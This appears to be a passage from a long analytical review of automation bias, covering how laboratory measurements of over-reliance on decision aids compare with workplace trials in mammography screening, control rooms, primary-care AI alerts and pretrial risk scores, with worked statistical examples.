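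Over nine months, researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, all under fictitious names, to the routine work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
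|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms among normal mammograms | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic, and at least one radiologist found each of the other 8. Radiologists in both settings saw the marks of a computer-aided detection program, so these are miss rates with an aid. This comparison used new readings in both settings, unlike Soh's, so regression to the mean cannot explain the gap.

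However, Evans and colleagues concede that prevalence and setting changed together, and they considered it impossible to separate the two. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with 50 cancers at 1% prevalence would need 5,000 mammograms. Each radiologist would need 150 hours to read them at the speed of the laboratory session.

Evans and colleagues argue that any other explanation would need a factor that made radiologists perform worse when they believed the patients were real, whereas motivation should have made them perform better. But clinics differ from laboratories in more than motivation. Soh and colleagues mention one possible factor, the Australian standards that limit recalls to 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones. Such limits could make radiologists more reluctant to recall anyone, whatever the prevalence.

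We can check whether reluctance alone would produce the figures. In the standard model of detection, each image gives the radiologist an impression of how suspicious it is, and she recalls the woman if this impression passes a threshold. Impressions vary in the same way for images with and without cancer, but their average is higher for those with cancer. The distance between the two averages measures how well she can tell the images apart:

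distance = z(share of cancers detected) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The distance was 1.18 + 0.61 = 1.79 in the laboratory and 0.52 + 0.84 = 1.36 in the clinic. Detection fell from 88% in the laboratory to 70% in the clinic, and false alarms fell from 27% to 20%. If the radiologists had only raised their threshold, the distance would have stayed at 1.79 and false alarms would have fallen to about 10%. Something besides caution, such as a shorter search or more distractions, may therefore have made the radiologists less accurate in the clinic. But with only 50 normal mammograms, chance could also explain much of the discrepancy.

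Prevalence matters even more when an aid is involved, because it changes what the aid's output means. Suppose that an aid marks 90% of cancers and 10% of normal mammograms:

| | 50% of women have cancer | 0.5% of women have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Marked mammograms that contain cancer | 90% | 4.3% |
| Unmarked mammograms that contain cancer | 10% | 0.06%, or 1 in about 1,800 |

In a laboratory study where half the cases are cancers, a sensible reader would believe most of the software's marks and still search the unmarked images carefully. In a screening programme, where cancer is rare, the same reader would doubt most marks and find almost nothing in the unmarked images. A trial with many cancers can therefore overstate commission errors (acting on a false mark) and understate omission errors (missing a cancer the software did not mark), even with the same software.

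### Computer-aided detection in routine mammography

Some studies favoured computer-aided detection, the earlier generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In a study by Gromet's group, described in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, a single radiologist with the software found a larger share of cancers while recalling only slightly more women. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a multicentre randomised trial, concluded that one radiologist with the software could be an alternative to two without it.

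That trial used double reading as its comparison, which was not standard everywhere. Gromet said that cost and staffing ruled it out for most practices. A clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram needs to know how the marks affect her reading, and some study designs cannot show this. If investigators ask her to finish an unaided reading first and then let the marks only add recalls, she can't dismiss a cancer because it was unmarked. At work, she may look at the marks early or search less because she knows they are coming.

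In routine practice, the benefit was hard to find. *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 American facilities, seven of which used the software. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% with the software, biopsies rose by 19.7%, and the rate of cancer detection did not change. The fall in specificity means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, so facilities recalled about 31 women for each cancer instead of 24.

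Fenton and colleagues also compared overall accuracy, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen woman without it. This probability was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without. The study did not assign the software at random, so the seven facilities that used it may have differed from the others in their radiologists or patients.

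Lehman, Wellman and Buist (*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, 2015) repeated the comparison on a larger scale after clinics had moved from film to digital images. The study included 271 radiologists at 66 facilities (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening*, 2015). They read 495,818 mammograms with the software and 129,807 without it (The ASCO Post, *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*). Neither sensitivity nor specificity differed. Radiologists using the software found more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, but this is not clearly a benefit because some of these growths would never become dangerous.

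The result most relevant to automation bias comes from radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software. *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography* (England and Jiang, 2015) reports that they found a smaller share of cancers when they used it. This is consistent with omission errors, but it doesn't prove that the software's marks caused the misses, because the radiologists may have worked at different facilities or seen different patients when they used the software.

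Older software for reading mammograms produced worse results in practice than the favourable studies had suggested. In the MASAI trial, however, radiologists using a newer system found more cancers in routine screening than those without it.

### The dispute over control rooms

Researchers who study industrial control rooms disagree about whether laboratory findings apply to professional operators. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from collecting information to choosing and carrying out an action. In a meta-analysis, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) found that a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people perform worse when the automation failed. This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Performance during failures worsened mainly when the machine chose actions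 as well as analysing information. Onnasch and colleagues attributed this to a loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what the system is doing and what it will do next.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) questioned whether higher automation has the expected drawbacks in complex work. They tested professional operators in realistic simulations of a nuclear plant and did not find those drawbacks. The difference from simpler experiments may arise because professional operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues beside them, and because a large plant may change slowly enough for them to correct a late response.

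Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey (2020) replied that this was not a proper test. They argued that Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen an unsuitable kind of automation, had not measured routine performance and had assessed situation awareness in the wrong way. They also said that the experiment may have been too small and that the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect.

The objection about routine performance is important because the theory predicts a trade-off between performance when automation works and performance when it fails. If a higher degree of automation did not help the operators when it worked, they had little reason to depend on it, and the theory does not predict that they would perform much worse when it failed. The objection about sample size is hard to avoid in this field because professional crews are scarce. An experiment in which ten crews each work at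 two degrees of automation has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation. Detecting a difference half as large with the same probability takes 34 crews.

A proper test would compare automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses the action, and would first confirm that the second kind improves routine work. The automation would then have to fail in a way that operators do not expect but could detect from their instruments. The investigators would need to state beforehand how large a drop in performance would matter in a real plant, and recruit enough crews for the confidence interval to exclude a drop of that size if there is none.

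Such a test would still not explain any difference between professionals in a realistic simulator and students doing a simple task. To find the cause, investigators could give students and operators the same simple task, with the same two degrees of automation, and then train some of the students to use the realistic simulator. For now, the reply gives good reasons not to treat Jamieson and Skraaning's result as a refutation. But their doubt about the earlier experiments remains, because finding a drawback of more automation in simple tasks does not show that it also affects experienced crews.

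### Colleagues who check

In many breast-screening programmes, a second radiologist reads every mammogram, so a mistake by the first does not necessarily reach the patient. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues simulated this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and could see the first reader's marks. The investigators decided at random whether the first reading came from an AI or from one of five other radiologists, and whether to tell the second reader which it was. The study's affiliations include Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

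The investigators counted each breast separately:

| First reader's error | Number | Corrected by second reader |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |

If colleagues at work catch errors at this rate, there will be roughly half as many wrong final decisions as you would expect from a trial with people working alone. Colleagues would probably catch fewer errors if they used the same aid as the first reader, because the same wrong mark could mislead them both. Second readers can also introduce errors, and in this study they dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

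The researchers report that second readers were more critical of the AI than of colleagues. Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14, 95% interval 1.45 to 3.15). This apparent evidence against automation bias has another possible explanation, because randomising the source of the first reading did not randomise which images each source got wrong. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. If the AI made more of the easily corrected mistakes, second readers would correct it more often without being more suspicious of it.

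The comparison that randomisation does protect is less favourable to the AI. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. (The abstract gives 85.2% and 79.5% as the AI's own sensitivity and specificity, but in the results these are the figures after the second reading.)

Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a human raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. These rates are 60 and 84 corrections, each out of 440 readings, which appear to include readings with nothing to correct. The rate would therefore change with the first readers' accuracy even if second readers behaved the same way, as would the pathology experiment's 7%.

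Sossavi and colleagues warn that a case set with so many cancers may have made readers more vigilant and increased the number of corrections, so they advise against using the correction rates as estimates for screening programmes. They consider the comparisons between conditions sound, because every condition had the same mix of cases. Those comparisons are sound for the readers in the study, but vigilant readers may also respond differently from less vigilant ones when told that a reading came from an AI.

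### Legal liability and freedom to ignore the aid

A doctor who rejects an aid's advice at work may have to defend that choice in court, a risk that participants in a laboratory trial don't face. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research with mock juries by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, and 78.7% of the time when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged. They did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, and also when they were told the AI's error rate.

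A radiologist who expects such verdicts has a reason to follow marks that she thinks are wrong. If missing a marked cancer would be 50 times as bad for her as a needless recall, she should recall any woman whose chance of cancer is above about 2% (1/51). With the invented aid described earlier, 4.3% of marked women in a screening programme have cancer, so she should follow the mark unless the image gives her further reason for doubt. She also has less to fear from missing an unmarked cancer, because the absence of a mark would support her in court. Liability could therefore increase both commission and omission errors.

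Research with jurors judging simulated cases shows that malpractice risk may give doctors an incentive to follow the AI. It could also encourage them to check the AI's results, since Bettelheim reports that Bernstein and colleagues found double-checking could reduce that risk. The research did not study doctors at work, so it doesn't measure how many respond to these incentives. Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents so far.

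Workers may also be free to ignore an aid, whereas many experiments put the advice on the screen for every case. If a wrong recommendation adds 30 errors per 100 cases among people who read it, but only 40% of staff open it, it adds 12 errors per 100 cases overall. This assumes that staff who open it are as easily misled as the rest, but they may trust it more, which would make the figure higher. Employers can reduce the freedom to ignore an aid, for example by requiring a written reason for every override.

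### Long experience and interruptions

Most laboratory participants first use the aid on the day of the experiment, while a radiologist may use the same aid for years. She might learn which of its marks to ignore, or stop checking them because the aid is usually right. Long use may also weaken her unaided skills, which would change the baseline for measuring the errors the aid adds.

A radiologist may use an aid for years without learning about its failures. Miglioretti and colleagues point out that American radiologists often do not carry out the follow-up examinations of women they recall, and have few chances to learn the outcomes. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, with cancer in 0.5%, sees about 25 cancers. If the aid fails to mark a tenth of them, it misses two or three a year, and she may never hear about those she also missed. A false mark is easier to learn from, because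 further tests soon show that the woman is healthy. Experience may therefore protect against commission errors more than against omission errors.

Of the four second readers in the double-reading study, one had used the AI for two years, one for less than a year and two not at all. Sossavi and colleagues saw no strong differences between them, but four readers are far too few to measure the effect of experience with the AI.

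Laboratory trials often leave out interruptions or simplify them. In the prescribing experiment, the interruption was a short dose calculation, and it did not increase the errors caused by wrong alerts. A telephone call on a ward can last longer, concern another patient and leave the doctor with less time for the prescription. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that interruptions at work are harmless.

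### When an average effect carries over

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, explain why the result of even a flawless trial may not apply elsewhere. A trial estimates the average effect among its own participants. That average depends on other things that help or hinder the treatment, which the paper calls support factors. It carries over to another place only if those factors are similar there, or if investigators know what they are and can adjust for them.

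The adjustment is a weighted average:

effect at work = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share at work)

Suppose wrong alerts add 30 errors per 100 cases among doctors new to the software and 10 among doctors who know its faults. If 80% of the doctors in a trial are new to the software, the average increase is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 errors per 100 cases. In a hospital where 20% are new, it is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14. The trial's figure is correct for its participants but almost twice the hospital's. A larger trial with the same mix would only estimate the 26 more precisely.

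The adjustment works only if the trial included every relevant group. If all the doctors in the trial were new to the software, no choice of weights could produce an estimate for experienced doctors. Similarly, a trial in which everyone worked alone could not be adjusted to estimate results at a hospital where a second person checks each decision.

For laboratory results to apply at work, the effect within each group of cases must also be the same in both places. Sossavi and colleagues reweighted their results to a cancer prevalence of 0.6% and estimated 208 recalls per 1,000 screenings with the AI reading first, compared with 168 with a radiologist first. Reweighting corrects for the mix of cases but assumes that readers treat each mammogram as they would if cancer were rare. The experiment by Evans and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that assumption, since radiologists missed far more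 of the same cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

In *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that many experiments are meant to test what a theory predicts, or to show that something can happen at all, rather than to predict what happens outside the laboratory. In one of his examples, Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys a choice between a wire "mother" that gave milk and a soft cloth one that did not, and the monkeys clung to the cloth one. Monkeys don't face this choice in the wild, but the result is still evidence against the theory that infants become attached to whatever feeds them.

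On this view, the flight and prescribing experiments refute the general claim that an aid cannot make things worse as long as a person makes the final decision, whether or not they resemble a real cockpit or ward. An experiment with students would not refute a narrower claim, such as that experienced doctors are not affected. But anyone making that claim would have to explain why experience removes the effect, and investigators could test the explanation.

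Mook's reply is convincing for experiments that test mechanisms, but it does not help a hospital that needs to know how many errors to expect. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different uses of the same experiment.

Wrong advice can cause more or fewer errors at work than in a laboratory, so a hospital cannot treat the laboratory figure as an upper limit. Suppose that wrong advice adds 20 errors per 100 cases in a laboratory. If people at work are twice as likely to follow an error because they rarely see one, the figure rises to 40. If a colleague also catches half of the added errors, it returns to 20, and if only 40% of staff consult the aid, it then falls to 8. Two hospitals with the same software could therefore have figures as far apart as 8 and 40, and no single adjustment to the laboratory figure would be right for both.

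## What a randomised trial at the workplace can and cannot measure

A hospital can run a workplace trial instead of adjusting laboratory figures, but the trial compares all the work done with the aid to all the work done without it. This gives the aid's net effect, which is the number of errors it prevents when it is right minus the number it adds when it is wrong. A hospital needs to know the net effect when deciding whether to use the aid, but the net effect does not measure how often people follow wrong advice.

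### Benefit and harm in one average

Consider an invented aid that is right in 98% of cases:

| | Share of cases | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 98% | 10% | 5% |
| Aid is wrong | 2% | 20% | 40% |
| All cases | 100% | 10.2% | 5.7% |

Total errors fall by 4.5 percentage points, so the hospital should probably use the aid. Wrong advice doubles the error rate in the cases where it occurs, but these are so rare that it adds only 0.4 points to the total (0.02 × 20). Right advice removes 4.9 points (0.98 × 5). In general,

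net change in errors = failure rate × harm − (1 − failure rate) × benefit

where harm is the rise in the error rate when the aid is wrong, and benefit is the fall when it is right. A trial that reports only the net change leaves both unknown, even if the investigators know the failure rate. Three very different groups of users could produce the same result:

| Response to wrong advice | Errors when aid is right | Errors when aid is wrong | All errors at a 2% failure rate | All errors at a 10% failure rate |
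|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never misled | 5.4% | 20% | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| Sometimes misled | 5.0% | 40% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Always misled | 3.8% | 100% | 5.7% | 13.4% |

The last column shows why the difference matters to a hospital. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the aid starts to fail in 10% of cases, people working without the aid would make errors in 11% of cases. The aid would still help the first two groups but would harm the third, and the hospital could not have learned from the original trial which group its staff belonged to.

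### Silent mode in the control group

Investigators can separate benefit from harm by running the aid in silent mode in the control group, so that the software produces an output for every case in the trial but only the other group sees it. Afterwards they establish the right answer for each case and compare the groups only on the cases where the output was wrong. In the invented example, they would find an error rate of 40% with the aid and 20% without it. Random assignment does not affect which cases the aid gets wrong, so these cases are comparable between the groups and the 20-point difference is the harm.

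This works only if people's use of the aid does not change its output. A mammogram stays the same whatever the radiologist does, but some aids read the notes that their users write. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of one such aid at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the patient's record during the visit and showed a red alert when it detected a serious problem. The study randomly assigned 57 clinicians to see the alerts and 49 to a group for whom the tool ran silently. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

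Comparison with the silent control group showed that clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them at first. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then coached these clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in their group and stayed at 40% in the control group.

However, clinicians may have been right to ignore many of the diagnosis alerts they left unresolved. Independent physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46% of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis. The fall from 40% to 20% shows that clinicians followed more alerts, but some of those alerts may have been wrong. Coaching people to resolve alerts could increase over-reliance as well as improve care.

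The alerts also changed what clinicians wrote before they saw any alert. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the control group. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. As a result, visits with red alerts were no longer comparable between the groups. In visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, clinicians with the tool made 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors than the control group, compared with 16.0% fewer in all visits. Only the comparison of all visits keeps the groups as they were randomised. The physicians judged the written records, so some of the improvement may come from better notes.

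In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later trial of AI Consult, with 103 clinicians and 9,347 patients in the main analysis. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate. According to ReachMD, a medical education site, the control group used the same record system with the AI feature disabled. Without silent alerts from the control group, the investigators cannot tell how often clinicians would have made the same errors unaided. The panel also reviewed only red alerts, so the 4.2% figure excludes problems the tool failed to flag.

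Silent mode still requires investigators to find the right answers, which may be most of the work. They cannot review only the cases where the person and the aid disagreed, because they would miss those where the person followed wrong advice. They also need accurate reviewers. In the study by Korom and colleagues, two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only a little better than chance on whether it contained a diagnostic error (0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

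Even a few mistakes by reviewers can distort the result. If reviewers of the invented aid wrongly reject 2% of its correct outputs, about half of the cases labelled as wrong advice are really cases of right advice. Where there are only two possible answers, people who correctly follow the aid in these mislabelled cases count as mistaken. The investigators would find error rates of 67% with the aid and 55% without it, instead of the true rates of 40% and 20%. Agreement with wrong advice would look much higher than it is, but the measured harm would shrink from 20 points to about 13.

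### How many cases a trial needs

The number of wrong-advice cases needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the error rates without and with the aid. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive. For 20% against 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24)/0.04, or about 80. But investigators cannot choose only the cases in which the aid will fail. At a failure rate of 2%, they need about 4,000 cases in each group to collect 80 such cases.

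Screening needs far more. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the aid fails to mark a tenth of these cancers, there are 0.6 unmarked cancers per 1,000 women. A trial then needs over 130,000 women in each group to detect a rise in missed cancers from 20% to 40%. Smaller effects require even larger trials:

| Errors without and with wrong advice | Wrong-advice cases per group | All cases per group at a 2% failure rate | Women per group for unmarked cancers |
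|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 4,000 | 133,000 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 14,500 | 483,000 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 54,500 | 1.8 million |

The net effect is much easier to detect. About 560 cases per group are enough to distinguish total error rates of 10.2% and 5.7%. Each group would then contain about 11 cases in which the aid gives, or would give, wrong advice. Those cases might produce two errors in the control group and four or five in the aided group. A trial that can justify buying an aid can therefore be far too small to measure over-reliance.

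A screening trial needs fewer women to measure commission errors than omission errors, because false marks are common. Suppose that an aid marks 10% of normal mammograms, and that these marks raise the rate of needless recalls among those women from 3% to 6%. Investigators then need about 750 falsely marked mammograms per group, which takes roughly 7,500 women per group. The trial may therefore give a good estimate of how readers respond to false marks but almost no information about how they respond when the aid fails to mark a cancer.

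All these figures assume that decisions are independent. If investigators randomise clinicians instead of cases, they must allow for similarities between decisions by the same clinician, using the correction described for laboratory trials, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. In the study by Korom and colleagues, clinicians contributed a median of about 400 visits each. At a 2% failure rate, this would give 8 wrong-advice cases per clinician, so m is 8 for the comparison of wrong-advice cases and 400 for the net effect:

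| | Net effect | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per group if decisions are independent | 560 | 4,000 |
| Cases per group if ρ is 0.05 | 11,700 | 5,400 |
| Clinicians per group if ρ is 0.05 | 30 | 14 |

With 400 visits per clinician, measuring the net effect now takes more cases than measuring the effect of wrong advice, because most of the extra visits add little information about how clinicians differ. Over-reliance may still be hard to measure, since clinicians may differ more in how they respond to wrong advice than in their overall error rates. If ρ is 0.2 for wrong-advice cases, the trial needs 24 clinicians and 9,600 cases per group.

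Randomising a limited number of clinicians can also leave the groups' patients unevenly spread across clinics. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, one clinic supplied 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the group with the tool, while another supplied 401 and 1,088. Treatment failed in 2.0% of patients in the control group and 2.2% in the group with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The uneven spread of patients may explain why adjustment changed the direction of the result. The adjusted result is compatible with a useful benefit or a slight harm. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting modest improvements in outcomes in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

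Randomising individual cases would avoid much of the loss of statistical power from clustering, but Agweyu and colleagues decided against it because clinicians might apply what they learned from the tool to cases they handled without it.

### What the MASAI trial answers

With 105,934 women, the MASAI trial was large enough to test whether AI-supported screening was acceptably safe. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Radiologists could have seen some of these cancers on the original mammogram, while others grew later. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

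| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin. The margin was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly ruled out a 20% increase. It did not establish a reduction, because the interval includes 1.

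Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", reports 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. These counts are correct for the women in the trial, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The evidence for better sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but most of the rise comes from additional cancers found at screening. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 with standard reading. With 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively, sensitivity was 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8%. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI support would still have been 78.4%.

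Radiologists found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Standard screening might have found many of the other additional cancers in the next round, and some might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers confined to where they began, which counts against the second explanation. The trial does not yet show how many women benefited from earlier diagnosis.

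These are the right comparisons for a health service that plans to adopt the same procedure. They do not show how radiologists respond to wrong marks, because the marks were only one part of the new procedure. The AI also assigned each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. A cancer in the AI group could have been missed because the AI had not marked it, or because there was no second radiologist to catch the first one's mistake.

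Silent mode alone would not separate these explanations. Suppose the AI fails to mark some cancers and sends them to a single radiologist, who would miss 40% of them without AI. If two radiologists judge independently and either can recall the woman, both miss a cancer in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases. If the absence of a mark raises the single radiologist's miss rate to 50%, the AI group would miss 34 percentage points more of these cancers than the control group. Removing the second reader would account for 24 of those points, and automation bias for only 10.

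To isolate the effect of the marks, investigators would have to hide them for a random half of the women and keep the triage and the number of readers the same. They would also need many more women. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872. At the invented rate of 0.6 unmarked cancers per 1,000 women, each group would contain about 32 such cancers, and the trial would have a 43% chance of detecting a doubling in the share missed, from 20% to 40%.

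### A randomised pretrial risk score

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested how a pretrial risk score affects release decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to give separate ratings for the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A set of rules then turns these ratings into a recommendation. The researchers grouped the recommendations into signature bonds, which release the person on a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires a deposit.

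Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, and prosecutors could not see or manipulate them. This amounts to random assignment, with the odd-numbered cases as a silent-mode control group. The published analysis covers 1,891 people arrested during the first 12 months of a 30-month enrolment period, so its results are preliminary.

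Imai and colleagues found that showing the score had little overall effect. The judge gave a signature bond to 74.8% of people when the score was hidden and 74.4% when it was available. But judges can change their decisions in opposite directions and leave the average the same. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the decisions separately for each recommendation, which was possible only because staff had also calculated the hidden scores:

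| Recommendation | Cash bail with score hidden | Cash bail with score shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

The judge became harsher when the score recommended cash bail (95% interval for the difference about 1 to 16 points) and probably more lenient when it recommended a signature bond (about −7 to 0.4 points). Overall agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%. The score therefore had some influence, although the judge still rejected almost half of its recommendations for cash bail.

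More agreement with the recommendations does not prove more over-reliance, since the recommendations could have been right. To count over-reliance, the researchers would need to know which people would have missed court or committed a crime if released.

### Selective labels

A court can learn that releasing someone was a mistake if that person then commits a crime, but nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done after release. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines the cases where the right answer becomes known. In Dane County, researchers need to know what each person would have done on a signature bond, but they can observe this only for people who received one. Some people pay cash bail and go free, but the deposit may affect how they behave.

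The problem is milder in breast screening than in decisions to jail people, where a longer follow-up cannot show what a jailed person would have done if released. Radiologists recall only some women for further tests, but a cancer they miss may later cause symptoms, which is one reason for MASAI's long follow-up.

Looking only at released people does not solve the problem. In Dane County, 29.9% of people released on a signature bond committed a new crime when the judge could not see the score, and 28.7% did when she could. She may have chosen better whom to release, but she may also have jailed more people, both risky and harmless.

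Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can nevertheless measure whether decisions improved. They treat cash bail as a false positive if the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. A signature bond is a false negative if the person then commits a crime. The data for new crimes, calculated from the counts in the paper by Imai and colleagues, are:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
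|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The unknown cases prevent anyone from calculating the false-positive rate in either group. But random assignment makes the total share of people who would stay out of trouble the same in both groups on average. If more of them receive a signature bond in one group, fewer must receive cash bail. Therefore

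change in false positives = correct releases with score hidden − correct releases with score shown

The estimated change in false positives is 52.4 − 53.1 = −0.7 points. The change in false negatives is 21.3 − 22.4 = −1.1 points, so the total error rate changed by about −1.7 points. Without adjustment for differences between the groups, the 95% interval for this total runs from about −9 to 6 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for these differences and also find no significant improvement. The score may have made no difference to the quality of decisions, but these counts do not rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

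The calculation requires that the score affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's choice of bond. If the judge tells a defendant that his risk score is high, and this makes him more careful to attend court, the calculation would wrongly attribute the effect to a better bond decision. The score could also lead the judge to order drug tests or monitoring, which the calculation does not account for.

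The same method can estimate how many errors wrong recommendations add, but not how often the judge follows them. Take an invented set of 2,000 recommendations for cash bail, with the score hidden in half of the cases:

| Out of 1,000 recommendations for cash bail | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 400 | 340 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 170 | 150 |
| Cash bail | 430 | 510 |

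Showing the score leads the judge to impose cash bail on 80 more people. Of these, 20 would have committed a crime and 60 would not. The recommendation was wrong for those 60, so imposing bail on them adds 60 commission errors.

To turn the 60 into a rate per wrong-advice case, investigators would have to divide it by the number of people in the set who would have stayed out of trouble. That number is at least 400, because that many did so with the score hidden, and at most 830, because 170 of the 1,000 committed a crime. The harm is therefore between 60/830 and 60/400, or 7 to 15 percentage points. The trial gives a single estimate of the number of added errors but only a range for the effect on each wrong-advice case, even before allowing for chance.

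Ben-Michael and colleagues also analysed recommendations for cash bail and signature bonds separately. Their results were similar to the overall result, with no clear sign that the score helped the judge decide when to override it.

### Judge alone, judge with the score and score alone

A court might also want to know whether always following the score would work better. The Dane County trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, but the researchers know what it recommended in every case. They can tell whether the score or the judge was right when the score recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, but not when the score recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail.

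Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst results that the unknown cases allow. When shown the score, the judge imposed cash bail against its recommendation in 7.4% of cases. In each of these, either the judge or the score was wrong, so the difference between their error rates could vary by up to about 15 percentage points, twice 7.4%, depending on the missing outcomes.

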